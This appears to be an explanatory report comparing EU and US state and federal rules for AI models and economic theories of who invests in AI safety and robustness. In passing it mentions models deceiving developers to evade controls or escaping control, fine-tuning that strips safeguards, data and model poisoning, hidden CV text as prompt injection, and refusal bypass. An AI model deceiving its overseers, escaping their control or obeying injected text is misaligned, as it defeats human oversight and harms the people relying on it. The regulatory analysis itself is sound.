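5. **Report.** The AI Office normally receives a report on the model before release. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two days, for major disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days, for serious harm to someone's health.

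The steps can repeat. Suppose that, under a developer's criteria, a model must not give a biology graduate substantial help in making a known pathogen, and tests show that the new model does. The developer removes some virology papers from the training data, adds a filter, and tests again. If the help is still substantial, the developer can't release the model without breaching the code.

The EU requires some level of safety for systemic risks, but the developer chooses that level at the third step. A cautious company and a reckless one could follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions about the same model. But the AI Office sees the criteria and the reasoning behind them, and can now order further mitigation if it finds them inadequate.

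The chapter covers models, not the systems companies build with them. But a model's effects depend heavily on what surrounds it, so under the code developers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that will contain the model and the compute available when it runs. The European Commission adds that developers' risk management must account for a model's use as an agent. A developer that expects customers to connect its model to email accounts and code editors therefore can't test it only as a chatbot.

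The code doesn't cover the CV tool's ordinary faults. Hiring software is a foreseeable use, but the developer has to consider it only to the extent that it contributes to a systemic risk. One could argue that a model threatens fundamental rights on a systemic scale if many employers use it and it consistently underrates the same group of applicants, but one tool's trouble with two-column CVs clearly doesn't.

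### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model developer

The software firm might fine-tune the model on CVs that experts have scored. The Commission intends its one-third rule for downstream modifiers to cover significant changes to a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Suppose the original model took 10^25 FLOP to train and the firm uses 10^21 FLOP for fine-tuning. The firm's share is

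10^21 ÷ 10^25 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

The firm's 10^21 FLOP is less than 1/3,000 of the threshold, which is a third of the original compute, so the firm takes on no model duties. If the model has 100 billion parameters, 10^21 FLOP is enough to train it on about 1.7 billion tokens, or 1.7 million CVs of 1,000 tokens each. The firm would need more than five billion CVs to reach the threshold.

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so a modifier can't calculate a third of it. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) describes the fallback threshold for these cases, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. A modifier that exceeds the applicable threshold mainly has to document its own changes and new training data, not the whole model.

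The rule spares thousands of small firms from duties they couldn't carry out. But the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, as Ansari notes, and it takes only a tiny fraction of the original training compute. A company could fine-tune a published model this way without taking on a model provider's duties.

It isn't entirely clear whether the European Commission could treat a small but dangerous change as significant. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case test in which the one-third figure only creates a presumption, which would leave room to do so. The Commission's own FAQ is less flexible and says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third.

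The code calls for the original developer to adopt safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how it releases the model. This is much harder for a developer that publishes the model's weights than for one that keeps them on its own computers.

None of this affects the software firm's duties under the use-based rules.

### California, New York and Illinois

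California enacted the first American frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a heavily amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that New York deliberately matched California's rules, and Illinois copied much of the same text.

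All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. The EU would classify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations as having systemic risk unless its developer successfully argued otherwise, but the model would fall outside all three state laws.

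The laws also set a revenue threshold. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The software firm has no duties, even if it fine-tunes a frontier model. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, that much compute.

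The duties concern catastrophic risk, which each state defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. It does not cover other large-scale harms, such as a model rejecting 100,000 qualified applicants.

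Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, listing such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report to the state any critical safety incidents, which can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must do three more things:

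- publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it
- summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, and the involvement of outside evaluators, in each release report
- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

A developer might use a powerful model to write its own software for months before selling the model to anyone. The internal-use summaries cover this use, which the EU's focus on the market could miss.

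The framework must address ten topics, including the capability levels that would signal a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at each level, and how the company decides on release, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. The table compares the rest, using the statute texts from AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

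| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describe the company's approach to ten topics | Describe "in detail" how the company handles the same topics | Same as California |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred |
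| Registration | Not required | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

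Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still report incidents, but the penalties don't apply to it. The penalties are also small for the companies they cover. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

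### Holding companies to their own rules

None of the three states sets a level of safety. California requires large developers to disclose their frameworks and makes it illegal for them not to comply with them. The California legislature noted in the statute that the major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily. Before SB 53, a company could quietly ignore its framework, but now it risks a lawsuit if it does.

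A developer can still change its framework. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification. A developer that finds its safeguards too expensive can therefore openly adopt weaker ones.

The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that promises six weeks of testing by outside experts for every model breaks the law if a test lasts only five, while almost any test would satisfy a promise of "appropriate external testing". New York's requirement to describe practices in detail should make vague frameworks harder to defend. Its new office within the Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. This gives New York more room than California to demand specifics, though its law remains a disclosure law that holds companies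 to their own promises.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

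Under the statute, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements and whether its internal controls work. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies meet their own standards. An auditor could therefore find that a developer followed a weak framework perfectly. But an audit can also reveal that a company skipped a promised test, which an outsider would struggle to learn from the company's website.

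New York's original RAISE bill would have gone further by barring a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. That would have been a safety requirement, even though the developer made the judgment. The amended law contains no such ban. According to the NYU center, New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

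The surviving requirements are close to what the leading companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The argument for starting with these requirements is that legislators don't yet know what level of safety to require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, argues that the companies hold much of the technical expertise, and that SB 53 lets them design their own practices while producing evidence for later laws. The report also says California needs to become better able to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Otherwise, the state would have little means of judging the companies' descriptions of their safety work.

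### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the most developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in early September, with the House Energy and Commerce Committee taking the lead.

The bill grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. She also reported that President Trump had signed an order days earlier setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

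According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would keep the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but identify large developers mainly by their spending. A large developer would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a very large developer, the revenue figure would be $5 billion and the spending figure $10 billion. These criteria would cover heavily funded companies with few sales that escape the state penalties.

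Large developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. But a new official in the Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the framework, so a company couldn't write an undemanding one.

The bill also sets a safety standard for very large developers. They would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to measure. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

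If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The summary doesn't describe an automatic ban for a model that falls short. A provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, compared with $1 million for most other violations. No American state law explicitly gives a regulator this kind of power over frontier models.

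A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would intervene earlier than the other laws. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy program that would test models above a compute threshold before their developers could release them. Government staff would do some of the testing that those laws leave to developers and the outside evaluators they choose.

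The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Act would preserve state rules for companies that deploy and use AI, so New York City could keep requiring employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias.

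## What does economic theory predict about who will invest in safety?

Economic theory predicts that a company will do too little safety work if it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Economists agree less about what happens when a law sets a minimum standard for only one company in the supply chain. In one theoretical model, a lenient standard for application builders leaves the product less safe than no standard would, because the model developer stops doing its share. In another, a lenient standard never has this effect. The results differ mainly because of when the companies agree on a price and how a builder reacts when the developer does less.

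### A developer, a builder and a safety floor

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between a developer, which makes a general-purpose model, and a "domain specialist", which adapts it to a particular use. The specialist is the application builder, or the software firm in the CV example. The game runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the builder or both.
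2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to some level of safety.
4. The builder raises that level or leaves it alone.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies split as agreed.

Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, the companies invest only in safety, and customers pay more for a safer product. Let β₀ be the level of safety after the developer's turn, β₁ the final level, and δ the developer's share of the revenue. The profits are

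developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

builder: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive the work is for each company. Because of the squares, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. The builder pays only for what it adds.

Solving such a game starts with the last move, which is the builder's. With no floor, the builder adds safety until another unit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. It therefore adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁, regardless of what the developer has done. The developer can work this out in advance, and its own best investment is δr/2c₀.

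The table shows the formulas' results when r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. The results are in arbitrary units and are not measurements of any company.

| Rule | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.40 on the builder | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 1 on the builder | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
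| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the builder | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Why a weak floor can backfire

Without a rule, the developer earns more by investing. If the developer invested nothing, the builder would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall from 0.1875 to 0.125.

If a rule requires the builder to bring the product's safety level to at least 0.40, however little the developer has done, the developer can invest nothing and still collect half the revenue from a product at that level. That gives the developer 0.20, slightly more than before. The builder does all the safety work for a profit of 0.04, which is still better than dropping out. The final product is less safe than it would have been with no rule, an effect Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

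The paper proves that in every game of this type in which both companies get some of the revenue, at least one floor on the builder backfires. A floor of 0.49, just below the unregulated level of 0.50, shows why. If the developer stops working, final safety drops by 0.01 and the developer loses half of that, 0.005, in revenue, but it saves the 0.0625 its work cost.

With an equal revenue split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A lower floor has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it. A higher floor makes the product safer, but until it reaches about 0.93, the developer still invests less than it would with no rule. If the developer gets only 20% of the revenue, the range that reduces safety narrows to 0.45–0.5, because the developer invests little to begin with and saves little by stopping.

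The table assumes that the split stays equal, but in the full game the companies negotiate it after they hear the rule, which can prevent some of the damage. With a floor of 0.40, two companies that wanted the largest possible joint profit would give the developer slightly less than 40% of the revenue. The developer would then have no reason to stop working, and safety would stay at 0.50. Negotiation doesn't help with a floor of 0.49. Laufer and colleagues find that the developer's share then rises to about 88% and safety falls to 0.49, and by their formulas the builder makes no profit. Under this kind of bargaining, only floors above about 0.44 reduce safety, so the loss is small.

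Real companies also spend money on making a product perform better. When Laufer and colleagues add performance to the game and solve 49,686 cases by computer, they again find that a safety floor can backfire if it is set just below the level of safety that companies would choose without regulation. In further simulations where only the builder faces a floor, the developer invests only in performance and leaves safety to the builder. They also give an example with one developer and three builders in different fields, where a floor on the builders makes two of the three products less safe.

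### Why companies might want a rule

The last row of the table is better for everyone than the first. Both companies earn 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and the product is twice as safe. They could try to agree on this without a law, but the builder would have a reason to break the agreement. Once the developer has invested 0.5, the builder can add another 0.5 as promised and earn 0.25, or add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125, which would leave the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it doesn't make the larger investment.

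A floor on both companies solves the problem by acting as a commitment device, so the builder can no longer back out. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both companies something, some pair of floors slightly above the unregulated levels raises both companies' profits. They suggest this may help explain why firms sometimes ask for regulation.

The strict floor on the builder alone also produces a safety level of 1, so a regulator that looked only at the finished product couldn't distinguish this rule from floors on both companies. But under the builder-only floor, the developer does only 0.293 of the work, just enough to stop the builder from quitting, and takes all the profit. With floors on both, each company does half the work and takes half the profit. The total cost is also lower, 0.50 instead of 0.586, because it is cheaper for two companies to make a moderate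 effort than for one to make a large one.

In this example, the developer and the builder each do best when the law regulates only the other. If the game is roughly right, we should expect model developers to prefer use-based rules. The EU has rules for both companies, but it doesn't fit the last row because its high-risk rules and its rules for the most capable models mostly cover different risks. For the CV tool's ordinary faults, the EU system looks more like a floor on the builder alone.

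### When builders compete and negotiate

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one developer that sells access to several competing companies. An example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which could damage the agency's reputation or bring a penalty. (Each agency is both the application builder and the deployer.)

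Here safety investment means collecting more data for safety training. The developer decides how much to collect, and then each builder negotiates its access fee. After that, each builder decides how much data of its own to add, and finally the builders compete for consumers. The developer's data helps all of them but fits each one's needs less well than the builder's own. If the developer collects n examples and a builder collects k, the builder's effective total is

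k + n^ρ,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's data carries over. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 examples from the developer are worth 100 of the builder's own.

Each builder's target for this total depends on what accidents cost it and how expensive data is. The builder collects whatever part of the target the developer hasn't supplied. If the target is 100 and the developer's data is worth 60, the builder collects 40.

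The developer may invest too little because it pays for its data before it negotiates fees with the builders, who each keep part of the benefit. For example, suppose builders pay a fixed subscription, ρ is 0.5, and the developer captures half of the gain from its work. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit, provided the builders still collect some of their own. The builders would be better off if they jointly paid for more data, but they negotiate one at a time.

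Having many customers, however, gives the developer more reason to invest in safety, because it pays for its data once and can charge every builder for the benefit. With enough builders, it may do all the safety work itself.

Tsoy finds that competition leads builders to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, since a builder with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. But competition can also leave builders with less to spend. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines investment in quality more generally and finds that lower prices can discourage builders from fine-tuning. In their analysis, policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers, while those that strengthen price competition do so only when computing or data preparation is expensive. An employer would find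 it much harder to compare how many good candidates two CV-screening tools miss than to compare their prices.

### What floors do in Tsoy's analysis

A minimum data requirement for application builders has no effect if they would have met it anyway. A higher minimum makes them collect more data, and the developer never responds by collecting less. The developer may even collect more, because its data now saves the builders more work and they will pay for that.

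A legal minimum for the developer's safety investment raises that investment but doesn't necessarily make the product safer. Suppose again that each builder wants a total of 100 and the developer supplies 60. If a law raises the developer's contribution to 80, each builder cuts its own from 40 to 20 and the total stays at 100. Safety improves only if the developer has to supply more than 100. A modest rule for developers can therefore change who does the work without changing how much protection the public gets. It may still be worthwhile if it saves many builders from doing the same work separately.

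Very strict floors at either level reduce profits, so builders may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market.

### Why the two predictions differ

Tsoy says the backfiring result arises because the earlier game simplifies costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining. Two differences in the formulas seem to matter most.

One difference between the models is when the companies agree on the price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on how to split the revenue before anyone invests, so a developer that leaves its work to the builder keeps the same share. In Tsoy's analysis, the developer negotiates after it has invested, so if it has done less, it has less to sell and receives a lower fee.

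The games also differ in what the builder does when there is no rule. In the earlier one, the builder adds a fixed amount, so a developer that does less makes the final product worse and loses revenue. A floor forces the builder to fill the gap, which makes it profitable for the developer to do less. In Tsoy's game, builders already fill the gap without a rule, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity to profit this way.

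Either difference would probably be enough to remove backfiring. Competition among builders affects how much they invest, but doesn't seem necessary for the result.

The CV example has elements of both. The software firm can see a model's price and try the model before signing up, which is closer to Tsoy's order of events. But a small customer usually pays the listed price, which won't fall because the model reads two-column CVs badly. If its customers complained, the firm would probably fix that fault itself, as Tsoy's builders do, but it couldn't fix a fault that only retraining would remove. Rules that demand slightly less than the market already provides therefore seem to carry a real risk of backfiring, but that risk seems a weak argument against use-based rules in general.

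### Whether buyers can see the work

Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the builders' existing liability to the developer, neither the amount of safety work nor profits change, because the developer charges a higher fee to cover its new costs. If this held in practice, it would hardly matter which company the law made liable.

But this result assumes that builders know how much safety work the developer has done. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes they don't. In its model, an expert such as a doctor pays for an AI system that sometimes gives false information. The developer can make the system more accurate, but the expert can't see whether it has. The expert can check an answer before relying on it, although checking takes effort and doesn't catch every error.

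If only the expert is liable when a patient comes to harm, the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it can't charge more for an improvement its customers can't see. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest, but can weaken the expert's reason to check the technology's answers. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when human checking is essential. If the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, they favor making the developer liable.

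The prediction of zero investment is too pessimistic for real developers, which have reputations to protect and customers who run tests. The software firm can measure how often a model misreads a sample of 500 CVs, and it can switch to another developer. It would find it much harder to tell whether the model gives false reasons for its scores. A rule that covers only builders and deployers can therefore push developers to fix faults that buyers can detect, but it does little about hidden ones. A law that makes developers tell builders about known failures, as the EU's postponed handover rules would, helps with some hidden faults because builders can then take them into account when they choose a model.

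### Who is the cheapest avoider?

Lawyers often put the duty on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) shows that whether this works depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

Sometimes only one party needs to take care. The software firm can strip hidden text from CVs, or the developer can train the model to ignore it, and requiring both would be wasteful. The law should then make whichever party can fix the problem more cheaply liable. If a court can't tell which party that is, it can choose either, as long as the two can easily agree to transfer the job. Splitting the damages is worse. Suppose a €60,000 fix would prevent €100,000 of expected harm. If each company has to pay half the damages, each saves only €50,000 by paying for the fix, so neither does.

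In other cases both parties have to act. The software firm might label the CV as material to assess rather than instructions to follow, but this works only if the developer has trained the model to treat labelled text that way. Making one company liable isn't enough here. That company can pass some of the liability to the other by contract, but then each bears only part of the harm and does too little to prevent it.

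Buiten and colleagues point out that the companies may need to pay more in total than one of them would pay alone. They give an example in which an accident causes €1 million of harm and has a 5% chance of happening, or 3% if both parties take care. After an accident, each party would pay the fraction of the harm that reflects the extra risk:

(5% − 3%) ÷ 5% × €1 million = €400,000.

The two payments total €800,000, which is less than the harm, and each party has the right incentive. But a court would have to know both percentages.

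Scholars also disagree about who can prevent AI harm at the lowest cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to identify the developer. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* argues that a securities firm using a generic model is much more likely than the developer to be able to prevent securities violations at low cost. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for physical injuries regardless of fault, partly because consumers are hard to deter.

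These positions concern different harms, so they are easier to reconcile than they look. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) makes a similar distinction for attacks. It holds a car park's operator responsible for preventing the loss when a driver enters with a fake number plate. When someone injects biased data into a product based on a language model, the paper would make the developer and the deployer jointly liable. Under the same approach, the software firm behind the CV tool would be responsible for handling two-column layouts, and the developer would be responsible for making the model honest.

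The approach needs someone who knows where each fault comes from, but according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no company in the chain has a complete picture, because users understand the purpose but may not know about faults that others found earlier. Holding only one company liable is also risky. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, warns that if several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in reducing it.

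Putting more of the burden on developers also has a drawback. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) find that a larger share of liability can make a manufacturer invest more in safety but may slow the spread of the technology. Slower adoption is harmful if the AI system makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.

### What the models leave out

Both games treat safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. That assumption may be reasonable for reading CVs correctly, but not for alignment work as a whole. A software firm can't make up for a deceptive model by testing it on more CVs. If a rule set a strict minimum for honesty, the firm would have to find a better model or withdraw its product. In an extension, Tsoy allows for several kinds of safety, each with its own measure of how well the developer's work carries over to the builders. That measure might be high for refusing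 to help with weapons and low for reading unusual CV layouts, so the best division of work would differ between the two.

Both games also leave out the employer as a separate company, so they can't be used to predict whether a recruiter will check the tool's output carefully, or whether a rule for builders would make recruiters less careful.

Both games make the even stronger assumption that enforcement is perfect, so a company that faces a floor either meets it or leaves the market. In practice, the software firm would assess its own compliance with the EU's rules. If it risks a fine of €150,000 and thinks regulators have a one-in-ten chance of noticing a violation, the expected fine is €15,000, so spending €50,000 on tests would look like a bad investment. A strict floor may then work like a weak one, which is the kind that can backfire.

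The most serious omission is harm to people who aren't customers. In the earlier game, revenue rises with safety, so someone is paying for it. But a rejected applicant pays nothing to the software firm, and most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no connection with the developer. If customers pay nothing for a certain kind of safety, companies in the simple version of the game won't provide any of it voluntarily. A weak floor then has no voluntary safety to displace and can't backfire, so the theorem has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

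Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes and covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. An extension also counts consumer harm that companies don't pay for. Counting that harm can reduce the ideal amount of safety work, but only if much of the harm is a kind that training can't remove. Safer AI is cheaper for companies to use, so they use it more, and every use carries some of that remaining risk.

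Liability is least effective for the largest harms. A company worth $20 billion can pay for at most 2% of a $1 trillion disaster, whatever a court decides. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows that companies check AI output too little whenever they pay for only part of the harm it causes, and stop checking altogether as their share approaches zero. This is a good reason to impose safety requirements on developers instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. But a requirement acts as a floor in the economists' sense only if it specifies a level of safety, and the American state laws on frontier models don't specify one.

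### Evidence from outside the models

Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy, and De Chiara and colleagues all derive their predictions mathematically. None of them tests the predictions against what AI companies spend on safety.

The nearest experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), studies how mock jurors reassign an AI system's share of the fault to the people and companies involved. An AI system can't pay damages, so reassigning its share either increases what the deployer or user owes or reduces the victim's compensation. The study uses the term "blame leakage" for fault not assigned to the deployer, on the assumption that the deployer should bear all of it.

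Jurors' decisions matter to the theory because companies respond to what they expect to pay. If jurors blame a rejected applicant for using an odd CV layout, the software firm has less reason to fix the tool, even if the law makes the firm fully liable. But the experiment measures jurors' decisions, not companies' investments, so it can't show whether backfiring happens.

A direct test would compare how much safety work developers do before and after a rule starts to bind only their customers. The EU's high-risk rules will create roughly that situation for hiring tools in December 2027. Researchers would need to start collecting data before then, either developers' spending figures or results from repeated tests of their models on tasks such as reading CVs.

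## Who makes an AI product robust under each kind of rule?

Under the EU's use-based rules, the application builder has to make the whole product robust, even if another company trained the model inside it. The capability-based rules require developers of the most capable models to protect them against attack and theft, but not to make them reliable at ordinary work. A builder can compensate for a lot of a model's unreliability with tests and extra checks, but it can't remove the cause. The model's developer can, but has no explicit legal duty to do so.

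### What Article 15 requires

The builder's duty comes from Article 15 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three respects throughout its lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

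To be robust, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The article suggests redundancy, such as a backup plan for when something fails. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if the CV tool learns from each month's hires and ranks career-changers low, employers hire few of them, and the next month's data seems to confirm the low ranking.

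For cybersecurity, the system must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address

- data poisoning, which means manipulating the training data
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which try to extract information about the model or its training data.

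*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act's robustness duty concerns accidents and its cybersecurity duty concerns deliberate attacks. Machine learning researchers call these non-adversarial and adversarial robustness. Under Article 15, a two-column CV that the tool misreads is therefore a robustness problem, while white text hidden by an applicant is a cybersecurity problem.

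Builders already have a commercial reason to make their tools work, since nobody wants to buy one that doesn't. In its impact assessment, the European Commission accepted that a business "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works", but it wanted the law to make substandard companies improve. Such a legal minimum mostly affects the worst builders. In Laufer and colleagues' model, it can also backfire if it ends up slightly below what the market already provides.

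### How much robustness is enough

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in one paragraph and a system "as resilient as possible" in another. Nolte and colleagues read the second phrase as defining the first. The provider must still consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may leave some acceptable risk in place.

The wording on cybersecurity is weaker, because a system only has to be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because a provider mostly controls its own system's errors but has less control over attackers. That reasoning suits a company that trained its own model. The situation is nearly reversed for the software firm in the CV example, which can strip out white text in an afternoon but can't fix the errors inside a model it rents.

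The Act also lets the provider choose how to measure accuracy, and the choice affects how robust a system looks, because researchers often measure robustness by how little a model's accuracy drops from ordinary inputs to altered ones.

Suppose the CV tool extracts the work history correctly from 97% of single-column CVs and 82% of two-column CVs, a drop of 15 percentage points. If the firm instead counts how often the tool makes the right shortlisting decision, the figures might be 95% and 92%, a drop of only three points. Both metrics are defensible, and a firm that wants its tool to look robust will report the second. Nolte and colleagues call for research into this kind of "robustness hacking".

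They also read Article 15 as requiring the provider to assess each component separately, including the model, and then combine the results into one for the whole system, so testing only the finished system wouldn't be enough. The software firm would have to assess the model by querying it, without access to its internals.

### What model developers owe

The developer of a general-purpose model has much lighter duties. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and the recitals mention leaks, theft, cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures. Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty to make these models resilient to noisy data or unfamiliar inputs. Developers of other general-purpose models have no duty of either kind.

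| | Resilience to errors and unusual inputs | Resilience to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | Required | Required |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | No explicit duty | Required |
| Other general-purpose model | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |

The American frontier laws don't fill the gap, since they cover only catastrophic risk.

The Act doesn't explain why it sets no robustness requirement for general-purpose models. Nolte and colleagues suspect the politics were too complicated, because these models weren't in the first draft and attracted heavy media attention during the negotiations. Another reasonable argument for the omission is that a developer doesn't know whether a customer will use its model to rank job applicants or write birthday poems, and the acceptable error rate is very different for each. But a developer can measure whether its model gives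 the same correct answer every time without knowing how it will be used.

### How far the Code of Practice fills the gap

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary code for model developers, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "lack of performance reliability" among ten model tendencies that could be a source of systemic risk. A developer that signs the code must consider this list when it looks for risks.

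However, unreliability isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Any other risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the companies that use the model. Misread CVs might meet the last two conditions if thousands of employers relied on one model, but they would probably fail the first because weaker models misread CVs too.

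Unreliability could qualify in a more dangerous setting. If operators let a frontier model run part of a power grid because it was the first model that could, an occasional mistake could cause a major accident. The code lists major accidents and harm to critical infrastructure as examples of risks to consider. A developer that expected this use would have reason to test how often the model fails.

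The code's testing rules mostly concern a model's best performance, though. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do by giving it tools and more computing power, improving their prompts and fine-tuning it. This makes sense for weapons, where an attacker might need only one good set of instructions. But an employer needs to know how badly the tool performs when it goes wrong, and a developer could follow the code carefully without finding that out.

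Safeguards are an exception. The code requires them to withstand attacks, including attempts to bypass a model's refusals, so the developer has to look for cases where they fail.

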